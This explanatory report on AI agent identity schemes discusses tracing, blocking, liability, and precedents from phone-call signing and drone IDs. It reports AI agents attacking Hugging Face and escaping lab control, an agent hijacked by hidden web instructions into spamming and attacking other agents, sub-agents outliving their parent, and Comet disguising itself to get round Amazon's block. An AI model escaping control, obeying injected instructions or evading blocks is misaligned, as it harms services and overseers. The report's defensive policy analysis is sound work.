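By 21 July, OpenAI had publicly said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the legal dispute was only beginning. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued two OpenAI entities. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The state seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the state's unfair competition law.

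In its public reply, OpenAI doesn't contest that its agents carried out the hack. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that a spokesperson said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed. The dispute is about how careful OpenAI was and what it told people. An ID could help establish which agents did what and when, but it couldn't show whether the safeguards were good enough or whether a public statement about them was misleading.

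The party under investigation may also hold most of the evidence. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state's complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to provide detailed information about all of the incidents it knew of. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations, but they point to a weakness in any ID scheme where the identifier leads to the deployer's own logs, because an investigator can know exactly which record to request and still have to fight to get it.

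*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) describes a similar gap in the technical standards. Current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether whoever gave the permission had the authority to do so. For example, if an employee who has no right to sign contracts lets an agent sign them, every credential in the chain may be valid, but the company may still deny that it agreed to anything. The paper proposes registering agents as legal objects, each tied to one or more identified people or companies.

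A company can't easily escape responsibility by blaming its agent. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. They also argue that a company can't excuse itself by saying nobody could have predicted its agent's actions. They reason that a deployer should expect agents to exceed their instructions sometimes, because so many incidents have been published, even if it can't foresee exactly how.

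A trace's value to a victim depends largely on the liability rule. If the law requires proof of carelessness, the hotel with forty unwanted bookings has to connect the bookings to a04, connect a04 to a company or user, and then show that this party was careless. Under strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was careless, the hotel could skip the last step, often the most expensive, and would mainly need to prove the two connections. Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for deployers as an open question and warn that companies might avoid using agents if they faced it without practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

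## Can an ID be used to stop one agent without stopping others?

When an agent books forty unwanted hotel rooms, stopping it is more urgent for the hotel than going to court, because a case can take years and the agent could book forty more rooms tomorrow. An ID can let the hotel block that agent while still accepting bookings from all the others, as long as the agent keeps showing the same ID. The ID helps much less if a blocked agent can get a new one for free.

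### From a complaint to a shutdown

Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that runs continually in the background and recommends films and products to its user. It shows its ID to each search engine and discussion forum it visits. Then it malfunctions, perhaps because of hidden instructions on a page, and starts to spam the forums, overload the search engines and attack other agents with hidden instructions of its own.

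1. Each affected service flags the agent and blocks its ID.
2. The services find the deployer's name in the ID and report the problem.
3. The deployer receives several reports about the same ID and investigates.
4. If the reports are right, the deployer may shut the agent down and tell the user.

The block in step 1 protects only the service that imposes it, so protecting everyone else requires the shutdown in step 4. A shutdown needs the cooperation of whoever runs the agent, and Chan and colleagues concede that a deployer may not respond. The deployer also has to look for sub-agents, which can keep running after their parent stops. If some of them run at another company, the deployer has to ask that company to stop them.

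A forum could instead revoke the agent's API token or block its IP address, but neither measure protects other services. Revoking the token can also cut off the user's other agents, and blocking an IP address at a large deployer may cut off thousands of customers.

Another option is to tell the user, who could then switch the agent off. Chan and colleagues think this could work if the software makes the warning easy to notice. But they see IDs as a useful backup, because someone running dozens of agents in the background may not be paying attention.

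### How much should a block cover?

Suppose North runs 100,000 agents for 40,000 users, and 70,000 of the agents use the model version north-2. One user has five agents, all on north-2, and one of the five is spamming a forum. The forum could block any of the following:

| What the forum blocks | What this stops | Other agents it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | One hijacked or badly instructed session | None |
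| The user | Further spam from the same person's agents | 4 |
| The model version | A fault that all agents on north-2 share | 69,999 |
| The deployer | Abuse through a company that ignores complaints | 99,999 |

The right choice depends on the cause, which the forum usually doesn't know at first. It could start by blocking the one instance and widen the block if the trouble continues. If another of the same user's agents starts spamming, the user is probably the cause. If agents of unrelated users all misbehave in the same way, the fault may be in the model, or they may all have read the same malicious page.

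In the second case, a deployer could pause only the agents that have read the page. The forum couldn't do this itself, because it doesn't know what else the agents have read. Chan and colleagues allow for such groups when they suggest that an incident record could cover all instances that share a property, such as harmful instructions in the system prompt.

Starting with the narrowest block is a mistake when the possible harm is severe. If a bank sees several agents on north-2 emptying accounts, it should probably refuse all 70,000 agents there for an hour while it finds out why.

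### How much harm happens before the block?

Even a precise block comes too late for some victims. A simple formula gives the number of harmful actions that an agent completes first:

```
harmful actions = actions per second x (detection time + propagation time)
```

Detection time is the time from the first harmful action until somebody recognises the problem. Propagation time is how long the block then takes to reach the services that need it. If an agent takes 5 harmful actions a second, detection takes 10 minutes and propagation takes 5 minutes, the agent will take 5 × (600 + 300) = 4,500 harmful actions before the block reaches those services.

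An ID mainly shortens the propagation time, because services can share a short string that identifies the same agent to all of them. If the block reached every service instantly, the total would fall to 3,000. Reducing it much further would require someone to notice the problem sooner. Combining reports from several services can help a little, but earlier detection depends mostly on whoever monitors the agent.

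The formula counts actions, but some actions do much more harm than others. A search engine can handle 4,500 malformed requests, while 4,500 payments of 20 euros total 90,000 euros.

### What if the agent comes back with a new ID?

Suppose the agent gets a new ID immediately after each block, and services again need 15 minutes to detect it and alert each other. They will block it 96 times in a day, but it will still complete 96 × 4,500 = 432,000 harmful actions, as many as if nobody had blocked it. If each new ID took an hour to obtain, the agent would be active for only 15 minutes in every 75, and the total would fall to 86,400.

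Instance-level blocks work well against accidents, where the user doesn't want to continue, but badly against users who do, because they can get a new instance identifier by starting a new chat.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed the same problem among people on the early web, who could abandon a username with a bad reputation and register another. In their model, many players repeatedly meet at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. Players can change their names, occasionally make mistakes, and eventually leave.

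If everyone treated newcomers well, a player could cheat, return under a new name and be treated well again. Established players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly at first, which puts a player who changes names at a disadvantage even if registering the new name is free. Honest newcomers suffer too, because established players can't tell them from cheaters who have changed names. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable pattern of behaviour can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one.

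A forum could apply the idea to agents by letting each new ID post only once an hour during its first week. But most chat sessions end long before then, so almost every agent would be a newcomer for as long as it ran. Restrictions on newcomers therefore have to attach to something that lasts longer than an instance, such as the principal, the deployer or a credential that is hard to replace.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives to dues. One is to charge for identifiers, which lets newcomers earn trust immediately but excludes people who can't afford the fee or would gain too little to justify it. The other is to give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace. A registry could similarly give the forum a single lasting code for each principal, so that the forum could block all of that principal's agents without learning the principal's name.

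Linking IDs to verified people makes a blocked ID expensive but not impossible to replace. Suppose a scammer pays a student 200 euros for each new identity, sends 5 messages a second, and earns 100 euros from one message in a thousand. If services block each identity after 15 minutes, the scammer sends 4,500 messages and earns about 450 euros, for a profit of about 250 euros. If they block it after 3 minutes, the scammer sends only 900 messages, earns about 90 euros, and loses money. A moderate price for new identities can make such a scam unprofitable if services block them quickly.

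### Must an agent identify itself to a site that may refuse it?

A site that can recognise an agent can also block it, so the company behind the agent may prefer not to identify it. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity arose from this conflict. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and demanded that Comet's agents identify themselves in Amazon's store. According to the letter, Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. If so, Perplexity needed only a software update to replace the blocked identity. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself after the block.

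Amazon argues that it has to recognise agents to protect customers' data and prevent a worse shopping experience. For example, it says Comet may not pick the best price and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post on the technology, is more sympathetic to users. It points out that people choose Comet because they prefer it to Amazon's own pages, where some sellers pay to have their products appear near the top. It also explains that browsers commonly imitate each other because sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's identifying text, for example, contains the names of its rivals.

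That history is a good reason for a new browser to resemble Chrome, but it doesn't explain why Perplexity didn't add a separate signal for the assistant once Amazon had asked for one. Perplexity probably didn't add it because Amazon would have used it to block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026).

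The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never connect to Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the hacking laws. It added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

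The court emphasised that its decision was narrow. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as negligence, or whether it would rule differently if a company had more control over its agent. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the August decision in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Searches in early December found no later ruling.

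Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint filed on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showing its users a message that unauthorised agents violate the store's conditions. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. About three weeks later, Meta began signing a small share of Muse's requests.

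The courts have therefore not yet settled whether an agent must identify itself to a site that may refuse it. Contract law may also shift the burden to customers. Schwarz, in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, notes that the rules on agents in Amazon's conditions are addressed to its users, not to companies like Perplexity. Amazon apparently suspended some customers' accounts at first, then changed its mind. Schwarz thinks acting against users may be more legally appropriate, since people are generally liable for what their agents do. But shoppers are unlikely to know how their browser identifies itself.

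Instance IDs would have let Amazon exclude one faulty Comet session, but they would not have resolved this dispute, because Amazon wanted to decide whether to admit Comet at all. Any reliable ID would make a blanket refusal easier, so agent companies need a reason to adopt IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents that show an ID skip CAPTCHAs. A legal duty to show an ID would also be easier to justify if sites couldn't refuse agents merely for being agents.

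### Limits that work without an ID

Loosemore recommends that services prepare both for agents that declare themselves and for agents they can't tell from customers. A service should therefore treat a logged-in session as evidence that somebody controls the account, without assuming that a human is operating it. Before any consequential action, it should apply limits that don't depend on knowing who or what is making the request.

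A spending cap is the simplest of these. If a shop limits each account to 300 euros a day, a hijacked agent can waste no more than that in a day, even if nobody notices the hijacking. A shop can also ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase. It should send the question somewhere the agent can't answer it, such as a separate phone, because an agent that controls the browser could click "yes" itself.

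The third measure is a way to undo the action. Suppose the shop holds every order for an hour before dispatching it. An agent that places 5 orders a second and is blocked after 15 minutes will have placed 4,500 orders, but the shop can still cancel all of them. A cancellation period might also have saved the user in the cheesecake example.

These measures also have drawbacks. Since the service can't tell people and agents apart, it has to impose the same delays and questions on both. A cancellation period can't retrieve private data that an agent has already published. Caps apply to each account separately, so an attacker with a thousand free accounts gets a thousand allowances. Caps therefore have the same problem with cheap pseudonyms as blocks do.

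Limits on single actions also don't control the total number of requests. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform started filing them. Each objection might be reasonable, but staff would still have five times as many to read. Loosemore acknowledges that the approach won't solve all such problems, and is unsure whether methods that work for payments will also suit benefits, health or housing.

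Loosemore recommends using these limits alongside ID checks. For a shop whose sales are easy to reverse, the limits probably matter more than the ID checks. IDs are more useful against something like forum spam, where each message does little harm and the forum has to recognise that thousands of them come from the same source.

### What if the block is a mistake?

Services will sometimes block agents that have done nothing wrong. A behavioural test may wrongly flag an agent, a thief may have used a copied ID, or a competitor may have filed false reports. If the block covers only one instance, the mistake does little harm, because the user can start another session. If it covers the principal and other services copy it, that person could within minutes lose the ability to bank, book travel or order medicine through any agent.

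This creates a dilemma. Cheap replacement IDs are a reason to block principals, but mistakes do the most damage at that level.

A reasonable compromise is to require more evidence for broader blocks. Software could immediately block an instance for a day. A person would have to review the evidence before a service blocked a principal, except in an emergency, when the block would expire unless someone confirmed it. Reviewers would still lack an agreed standard, since Chan and colleagues say it is unclear what information would justify refusing to deal with an agent.

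A user can't appeal a block without knowing about it. Loosemore advises services to give a reason when they refuse a request and to let people challenge what an agent did in their name. The deployer should also notify the user directly, because a hijacked agent may not pass on a message sent only to it.

If the appeal succeeds, the service can lift its own block, but other services may have copied it. Whoever maintains a shared blocklist should record which reports led to each block and send corrections as quickly as they sent the original warnings. Otherwise the user may have to make the same appeal to dozens of companies.

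Appeals also shouldn't force people to give up the privacy a pseudonymous ID was meant to protect. A user could sign the appeal with the key behind the blocked ID, which would show that they control it without revealing their name. This doesn't help if the dispute is about a stolen key, because the thief could sign an appeal too. In that case the user would probably need the deployer's logs as evidence.

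## Who issues or requires agent IDs so far?

A hotel can use an ID to trace or block an agent only if the agent shows one. Estonia, China, Singapore and the United States have begun work on agent identity, and payment companies have their own schemes. None of the government schemes described below requires an agent to identify itself to an ordinary website, so for now adoption depends on whether users and deployers have a reason to take part.

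### Why would anyone show an ID?

Most of the burden of an ID falls on users and deployers. The deployer has to build the system, the user gives up some privacy, and site operators who don't want agents can refuse theirs more easily. Most of the benefits go to others, such as a hotel that wants to know where to complain. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the pressure to adopt IDs to come from governments, services and large businesses.

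Governments already require identity checks for certain financial transactions, and they could similarly require banks and other highly consequential services to ask agents for IDs. Such a rule would be fairly easy to enforce because regulators can locate banks and revoke their licences, whereas not everyone who runs an agent at home is licensed or easy to find.

Chan and colleagues suggested that services could also encourage the use of IDs by offering plugins that work only for agents that have them. Plugins are programs that connect an AI system directly to a service. In 2024, agents worked better through plugins than by clicking through web pages, where they often failed. Chan and colleagues noted that anyone could write a rival plugin without the ID requirement, so a service might have to restrict access to the service itself.

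Suppose a person loads at most 10 pages a minute on a hotel site, while an agent loads 300. If the site limits visitors without an ID to 15 pages a minute, the limit won't slow people down, but the agent will take 20 times as long unless it shows an ID. The limit also won't slow an agent that needs only six pages to book a room, so this approach works better against bulk activity than against a single harmful booking.

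The plugin incentive has probably weakened since 2024, because assistants such as Comet and Muse now shop through ordinary web pages. Chan and colleagues also suggested requiring IDs from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA, but only as an interim measure, since software was already getting better at passing the tests. Proof of personhood, which shows that a visitor is a unique human without revealing which one, might eventually replace it.

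Large businesses could refuse or limit dealings with agents that have no ID, but small ones can hardly afford to. If 2% of agents have IDs, a hotel that requires them loses 98% of its agent bookings to hotels that don't. Deployers gain little from adding IDs while so few hotels require them. An institution that agents can't easily avoid, such as a bank or a payment network, probably has to be the first to require them.

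Chan and colleagues would limit any ID requirement to services through which an agent can directly affect the world. Their two main examples are large financial transactions, including stock trades, and contacting people through telephone services, messaging or crowdwork platforms. They include the second because an agent that can persuade people to act for it can do much more than it could alone.

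If services required agent IDs, people who run their own agents could also have to switch to a commercial deployer or lose access, unless they had a simple way to get an ID.

### Estonia's agent code

On 17 June 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the codes would let AI act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others could verify and audit. An owner might allow an agent only to view data, to prepare a document, or to make payments up to a set amount.

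The government's main reason was that people otherwise have to give an assistant access to all their rights, services and data. Stan explains that an agent can't legally log in or sign anything in its own right in Estonia, so it uses a person's full credentials.

Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, argues in the personal essay *Built for Delegation* that Estonia's plan is much more modest than the legal rights for bots that many news reports described. Every resident of Estonia already has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registers, banks and pharmacies all use to refer to the same person. The code isn't secret, and knowing it doesn't give access to anything. To get access, a thief would need the person's ID card or phone and the PINs.

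Estonians also use these codes to delegate. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in under their own identity, and the tax board's system checks what the company has allowed them to do. Ilves counts more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Each permission links the code of whoever grants it to the code of whoever receives it, so an AI agent, which has no code, can't receive one.

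The design that Ilves describes would fill this gap with a second code for each person, which the person's software could use. The working assumption in August was that these codes would begin with 9, to set them apart from ordinary personal codes. With invented entries, the permissions might look like this:

```
granted by       granted to             may do                until
a company        accountant, 4...       file tax returns      31 December
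the accountant   agent code, 9...       read invoices         Friday
```

The second code represents the person rather than an agent. Ilves calls it a "digital twin", to which the person can connect one or more agents. Taavi Kotka, whom Ilves cites, says this is practical because a person may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day and needs one lasting identity to entrust to all of them.

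By October the plan had become a narrower draft law. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which relays a report by the public broadcaster ERR, says the original plan allowed companies to register agents and individuals to register several. The draft would at first let only individuals register agents, one each, and the government would see how this worked before going further. A shared register would link the code to the person, so authorities could check whom an agent was acting for.

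Pruul (2026), in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах*, reports that the government allowed 12 days for consultation and that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised the draft. Daily Baltic reports that no ministry had approved it by the deadline and that the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, said that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need a way to log in and sign about as strong as an Estonian ID card.

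Suppose an agent proves its identity with a password in a file on the user's laptop, and the user allows it to sign contracts. A thief who copies the file can then put the user's legal signature on contracts without the ID card or its PINs.

The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, argued for state regulation using the example of an agent that buys flights with its user's credit card details. A registered code wouldn't keep those details from the agent, or from anyone who hijacked it. Vahtras also described a smaller aim for the codes than the June announcement had suggested. She said they would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but wouldn't give agents identities of their own.

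Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026) describes it as an amendment to the Public Information Act that would let people register an agent code. Pruul's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill becomes law only if parliament passes it.

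In the Lisbon example, the user's five agents would have to share one code, or four would have none. If a04 booked forty rooms under a shared code, an authority could find the user, but the code wouldn't show which agent had made the booking. Withdrawing the code would stop all five from using it. Estonia is therefore planning what Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper calls identity binding, without an ID for each instance.

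The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate project on how public services can check what an agent may do. The project has a budget of 1 million euros and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. It distinguishes between permission to retrieve information, permission to submit or change something, and cases where a person must approve or sign. It will test these checks on one public service. If the register opens soon, people may therefore have agent codes well before most public services have a common way to check them.

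### China's "digital ID card"

China's market regulator released seven national standards on agent interconnection on 26 June 2026. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, cites the state broadcaster CCTV as saying that the standards create a unified identity framework for all AI agents. CCTV also expected them to reduce development costs because companies could use standardised components.

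The "card" is easiest to understand from the subjects of the seven parts, which *7 National Standards from the “Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection” Series Published* (2026) lists:

- overall architecture
- identity codes
- identity management
- agent description
- agent discovery
- agent interaction
- tool invocation

An identity code identifies the agent and a description lists what it can do, so other agents can find it, message it and give it work. The 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues also combined an identifier with attributes, but mainly to trace and stop harmful agents, while most of the Chinese series is about getting agents from different companies to work together. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) presents cooperation among huge numbers of agents on different platforms as a major industrial trend.

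The standards don't appear to be binding. CHEAA, a Chinese household appliance association, gives the series number as GB/Z 185—2026. China uses the prefix GB/Z for guidance documents, GB/T for recommended national standards and GB for mandatory ones. A regulator or a large platform could still make the codes a condition of doing business.

According to 0dev's *China Releases First National Standards for AI Agent Interoperability and Identity*, more than 2,000 codes had already gone to key industry agents. A single popular chatbot would use up that many almost immediately if every session received its own code, so a code probably identifies a product or a deployed agent. A hotel could use such a code to identify which AI travel agent had contacted it, but not which customer's session had gone wrong. The codes also differ from the national system, which is voluntary under present law and divides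 the link between agent and person across two government bodies.

### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to give agents their own identities and to link each agent to a responsible person or department. The advice mostly concerns how an organisation manages its own agents, so a hotel in another country that deals with one of them wouldn't necessarily see its identity.

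In the United States, NIST has concentrated on how companies can identify and authorise the agents they use. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper and asked for comments on applying existing standards such as OAuth to agents. NIST doesn't regulate companies, and its guidance is generally voluntary, though it can become binding when a contract or another agency's rule refers to it.

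In August 2026, Doug Cossa, who has served as chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for agent "birth certificates", though his call created no legal duty. The phrase suggests a record made when an agent starts, which would help an investigator find out where the agent came from.

### Payment networks and company directories

Payment networks have more leverage than most services, because a shopping agent that can't pay is of little use. They also have existing contracts with the banks and merchants involved.

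Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It extends tokenisation, which replaces the real card number with a substitute that works only under set conditions. The network can tie the substitute to a particular agent and to limits the cardholder has approved. This addresses Vahtras's example more directly than a register does, because the agent never needs the real card number.

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Under the protocol, approved shopping agents sign their requests, and the merchant checks the signature against a published key. The merchant can then admit approved agents and still block unknown bots.

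Neither scheme covers an agent that spams a forum or makes scam calls without paying anyone. An agent can also avoid both schemes by entering an ordinary card number on a checkout page, as a person would.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees legal entity identifiers, which are 20-character codes for companies and other organisations. Anyone can look up a code to find the organisation's registered name and address. GLEIF proposes to build agent credentials on a digitally signed version of these identifiers, so that a counterparty could check which organisation is behind an agent.

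This would help a supplier that receives a large order from an unfamiliar company's agent. It would do little for the Lisbon user, who is a private person and has no such code. But a gatekeeper can give companies a strong reason to get a code. Since 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to obtain a corporate client's code before trading on the client's behalf.

Employers can most easily get agent IDs adopted, because they can deny access to their own files and databases to any agent missing from their directory. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID works this way, but its IDs have no use outside the employer's directory, so requiring them doesn't help anyone else.

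The table shows where the schemes stood in early December 2026.

| Scheme | Unit identified | Link to a person or company | Who can look it up | Mandatory? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | A person's registered agent, one each at first | A named individual | Authorities | No | Planned; cabinet approved the bill |
| China's interconnection standards | Probably a product or deployed agent | Unclear | Unclear | No, guidance | Published June 2026 |
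| China's split-knowledge system | An agent with a lasting address | A verified person or company | A legal authority, through two bodies | No | Launch planned for the third quarter; no report of one |
| Singapore's framework | An organisation's agent | A responsible person or department | The organisation | No | Published January 2026 |
| NIST's work | Agents that companies use | Under study | Under study | No | Early work |
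| Payment networks | An approved agent or its provider | The cardholder, through the bank | The network; merchants can check approval | Only for those who join | Announced 2025 |
| GLEIF's proposal | An organisation and its agents | The organisation | Anyone, for the organisation's code | No | Codes exist; agent credentials proposed |
| Company directories | A deployment | A sponsor | The company's administrators | If the employer requires it | In use |

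### How many agents identify themselves?

The best available figure comes from the AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues, in which only one of 30 agents signed its requests at the end of 2025. The number is probably higher now, because Google and Meta have since begun tests in which they sign some of their agents' requests. The index also counts products rather than traffic, and one product may send more requests than the other 29 together.

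China's figure of 2,000 is the number of codes issued, which doesn't show how often agents present them or how often anyone checks them. It is also small compared with the number of agent instances in use. For example, about 1,200 agents communicated on a single message board in the Hugging Face incident.

Measuring the share of agents that identify themselves is hard because a company such as Cloudflare can count signed requests but can't reliably count unsigned ones from agents, many of which look like a person using Chrome. Researchers could instead send each major agent to a website they control and record what identifying information it sends, as Willison did with ChatGPT agent. Repeating that test every few months, with several sessions of each agent, would show how many products sign their requests and whether any of them gives each session its own identifier.

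## What have ID schemes for calls, drones and websites achieved?

Agent IDs are too new for anyone to have measured whether they reduce harm, but identifiers for telephone calls, drones and websites have been in use for years. These schemes have made some things easier to trace or check. None has kept fraudsters out by itself, because fraudsters can often get a valid identifier, and people who could act on the information an identifier provides often don't.

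### How US telephone companies sign calls

A scammer can make a false number appear on a victim's phone, such as the number of the victim's bank. Telephone companies in the United States use a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN to make this harder. The company that puts a call onto the network signs a short message containing the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature.

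The message also includes one of three *attestation levels*, which show how much the signing company knows:

- **A**: it can identify its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number.
- **B**: it can identify its customer but hasn't verified the right to use the number.
- **C**: it has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad.

An A doesn't mean that the call is honest. A scammer who rents a number openly and calls from it qualifies for one.

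Large phone companies have had to sign calls since mid-2021, but many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, measures the share of signed calls among those its customers receive. That share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, according to *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules by the FCC, the US telephone regulator. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share at 54.8% in August 2026, the highest so far.

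One reason for the gap is that the signature can travel only over internet-based networks, so a call that passes through older equipment loses it. Some businesses told the FCC that scammers deliberately route calls this way. Small carriers are also far behind large ones in signing calls. TNS (2026), another vendor, found that 85% of calls between the largest carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller ones.

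### Do signatures separate good calls from bad ones?

TransNexus also publishes the share of robocalls (automated calls) at each level. For every 100,000 calls that arrived in August 2026, its percentages imply roughly the following:

| Level | Calls | Share that were robocalls | Robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33,800 | 1.6% | 540 |
| B | 5,700 | 3.8% | 220 |
| C | 8,000 | 7.8% | 620 |

The table leaves out unsigned calls and about 7,300 signed calls for which TransNexus gives no level.

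A call with an A was about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as one with a C, so the level helps companies filter calls. But so many calls have an A that they still make up about 39% of the robocalls in the table. According to an industry filing quoted by the FCC, 48% of illegal calls had an A.

Some of these calls should not have received an A. The company Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that used a false number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Bankers examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B.

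The signing company chooses the level itself and earns money from the calls. An agent deployer would be in a similar position if it could vouch for its own paying customers without anyone checking.

### Who removes a company that signs bad calls?

The worst offenders don't seem especially hard to find. In an analysis by ZipDX, a telephone company, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry body, sets the rules for revoking the token a company needs to get signing certificates.

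STI-GA (2026) reports that 99 companies lost their tokens in 2025 for not paying fees, and another 99 for not supplying the revenue data used to calculate those fees. Only seven lost theirs after the FCC removed them from its database of companies with plans against robocalls. According to the FCC, STI-GA has never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing data. It has revoked tokens in response to FCC enforcement, and some companies corrected their signing after complaints.

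The authority has reason to be cautious because a wrongful revocation could disrupt honest customers' calls. But companies that sign calls improperly have faced little risk of punishment, and the smallest companies pay only $450 a year to take part.

The FCC wants the authority to vet companies before giving them tokens and to use evidence from call-tracing investigators. It also asks whether ten business days would be enough time to review evidence and act. A company that placed five scam calls a second could place about six million in those two weeks.

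The FCC has other ways to exclude companies. On 19 November 2026, it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

### Has signing made calls easier to trace?

Without a signature, investigators have to ask the company that delivered a call which company it got the call from, then ask that company the same question, and so on back to the start. A signature can let them go directly to the company where the call began. ZipDX told the FCC that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of traces. STI-GA says signatures make tracing faster, but it doesn't say by how much.

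Companies used to be able to have calls signed with somebody else's certificate, so a signature could lead to the wrong company. The FCC recently began requiring them to use their own, which should reduce this problem. More than 550 companies joined the system in 2025.

Even a correct signature identifies a company rather than the caller. The company may not know who made the call if it sold the service to a reseller that sold it to another reseller. The FCC has separately proposed that companies collect each customer's name, address and government ID number. Bode (2026), in *shaken/stir*, reports that 16 groups object to the loss of privacy. The dispute is much like the one over linking agents to verified people, but this one affects almost everyone with a telephone.

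Call signing's effect on the number of unwanted calls is unclear. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021, or roughly 4.2 billion a month. Its estimate for October 2025 was just under 3.8 billion, of which about 55% were unwanted (Cloud Communications, *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025*, 2025). Call-blocking software and prosecutions also changed over those years, so signing may have contributed little to the decline. In 2025 the FCC asked whether it should start judging the system by the illegal calls it prevents, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

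### Drones that broadcast an identifier

Under a US rule known as Remote ID, most drones that weigh more than 250 grams must broadcast an identifier, their position and their altitude by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Drones with built-in equipment also broadcast the position of the controls, so a police officer nearby could find the pilot. Owners of older drones can attach a transmitter or fly only in approved areas.

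Remote ID works much like a licence plate. Anyone within range can pick up a drone's identifier with a suitable phone, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't publish its register of owners.

Police had good reason to want this rule. Before it, Los Angeles airport recorded 205 reports of nearby drones over several years but identified and contacted the operator in only one case, according to Defense Daily.

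The FAA issued the Remote ID rule in January 2021 and began full enforcement in March 2024. Three months later, *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was building a tool for looking up drone owners but had no plan or timeline for releasing it. During a wave of mysterious drone sightings in New Jersey, one local police department told Fox News that it had no access to the FAA's data.

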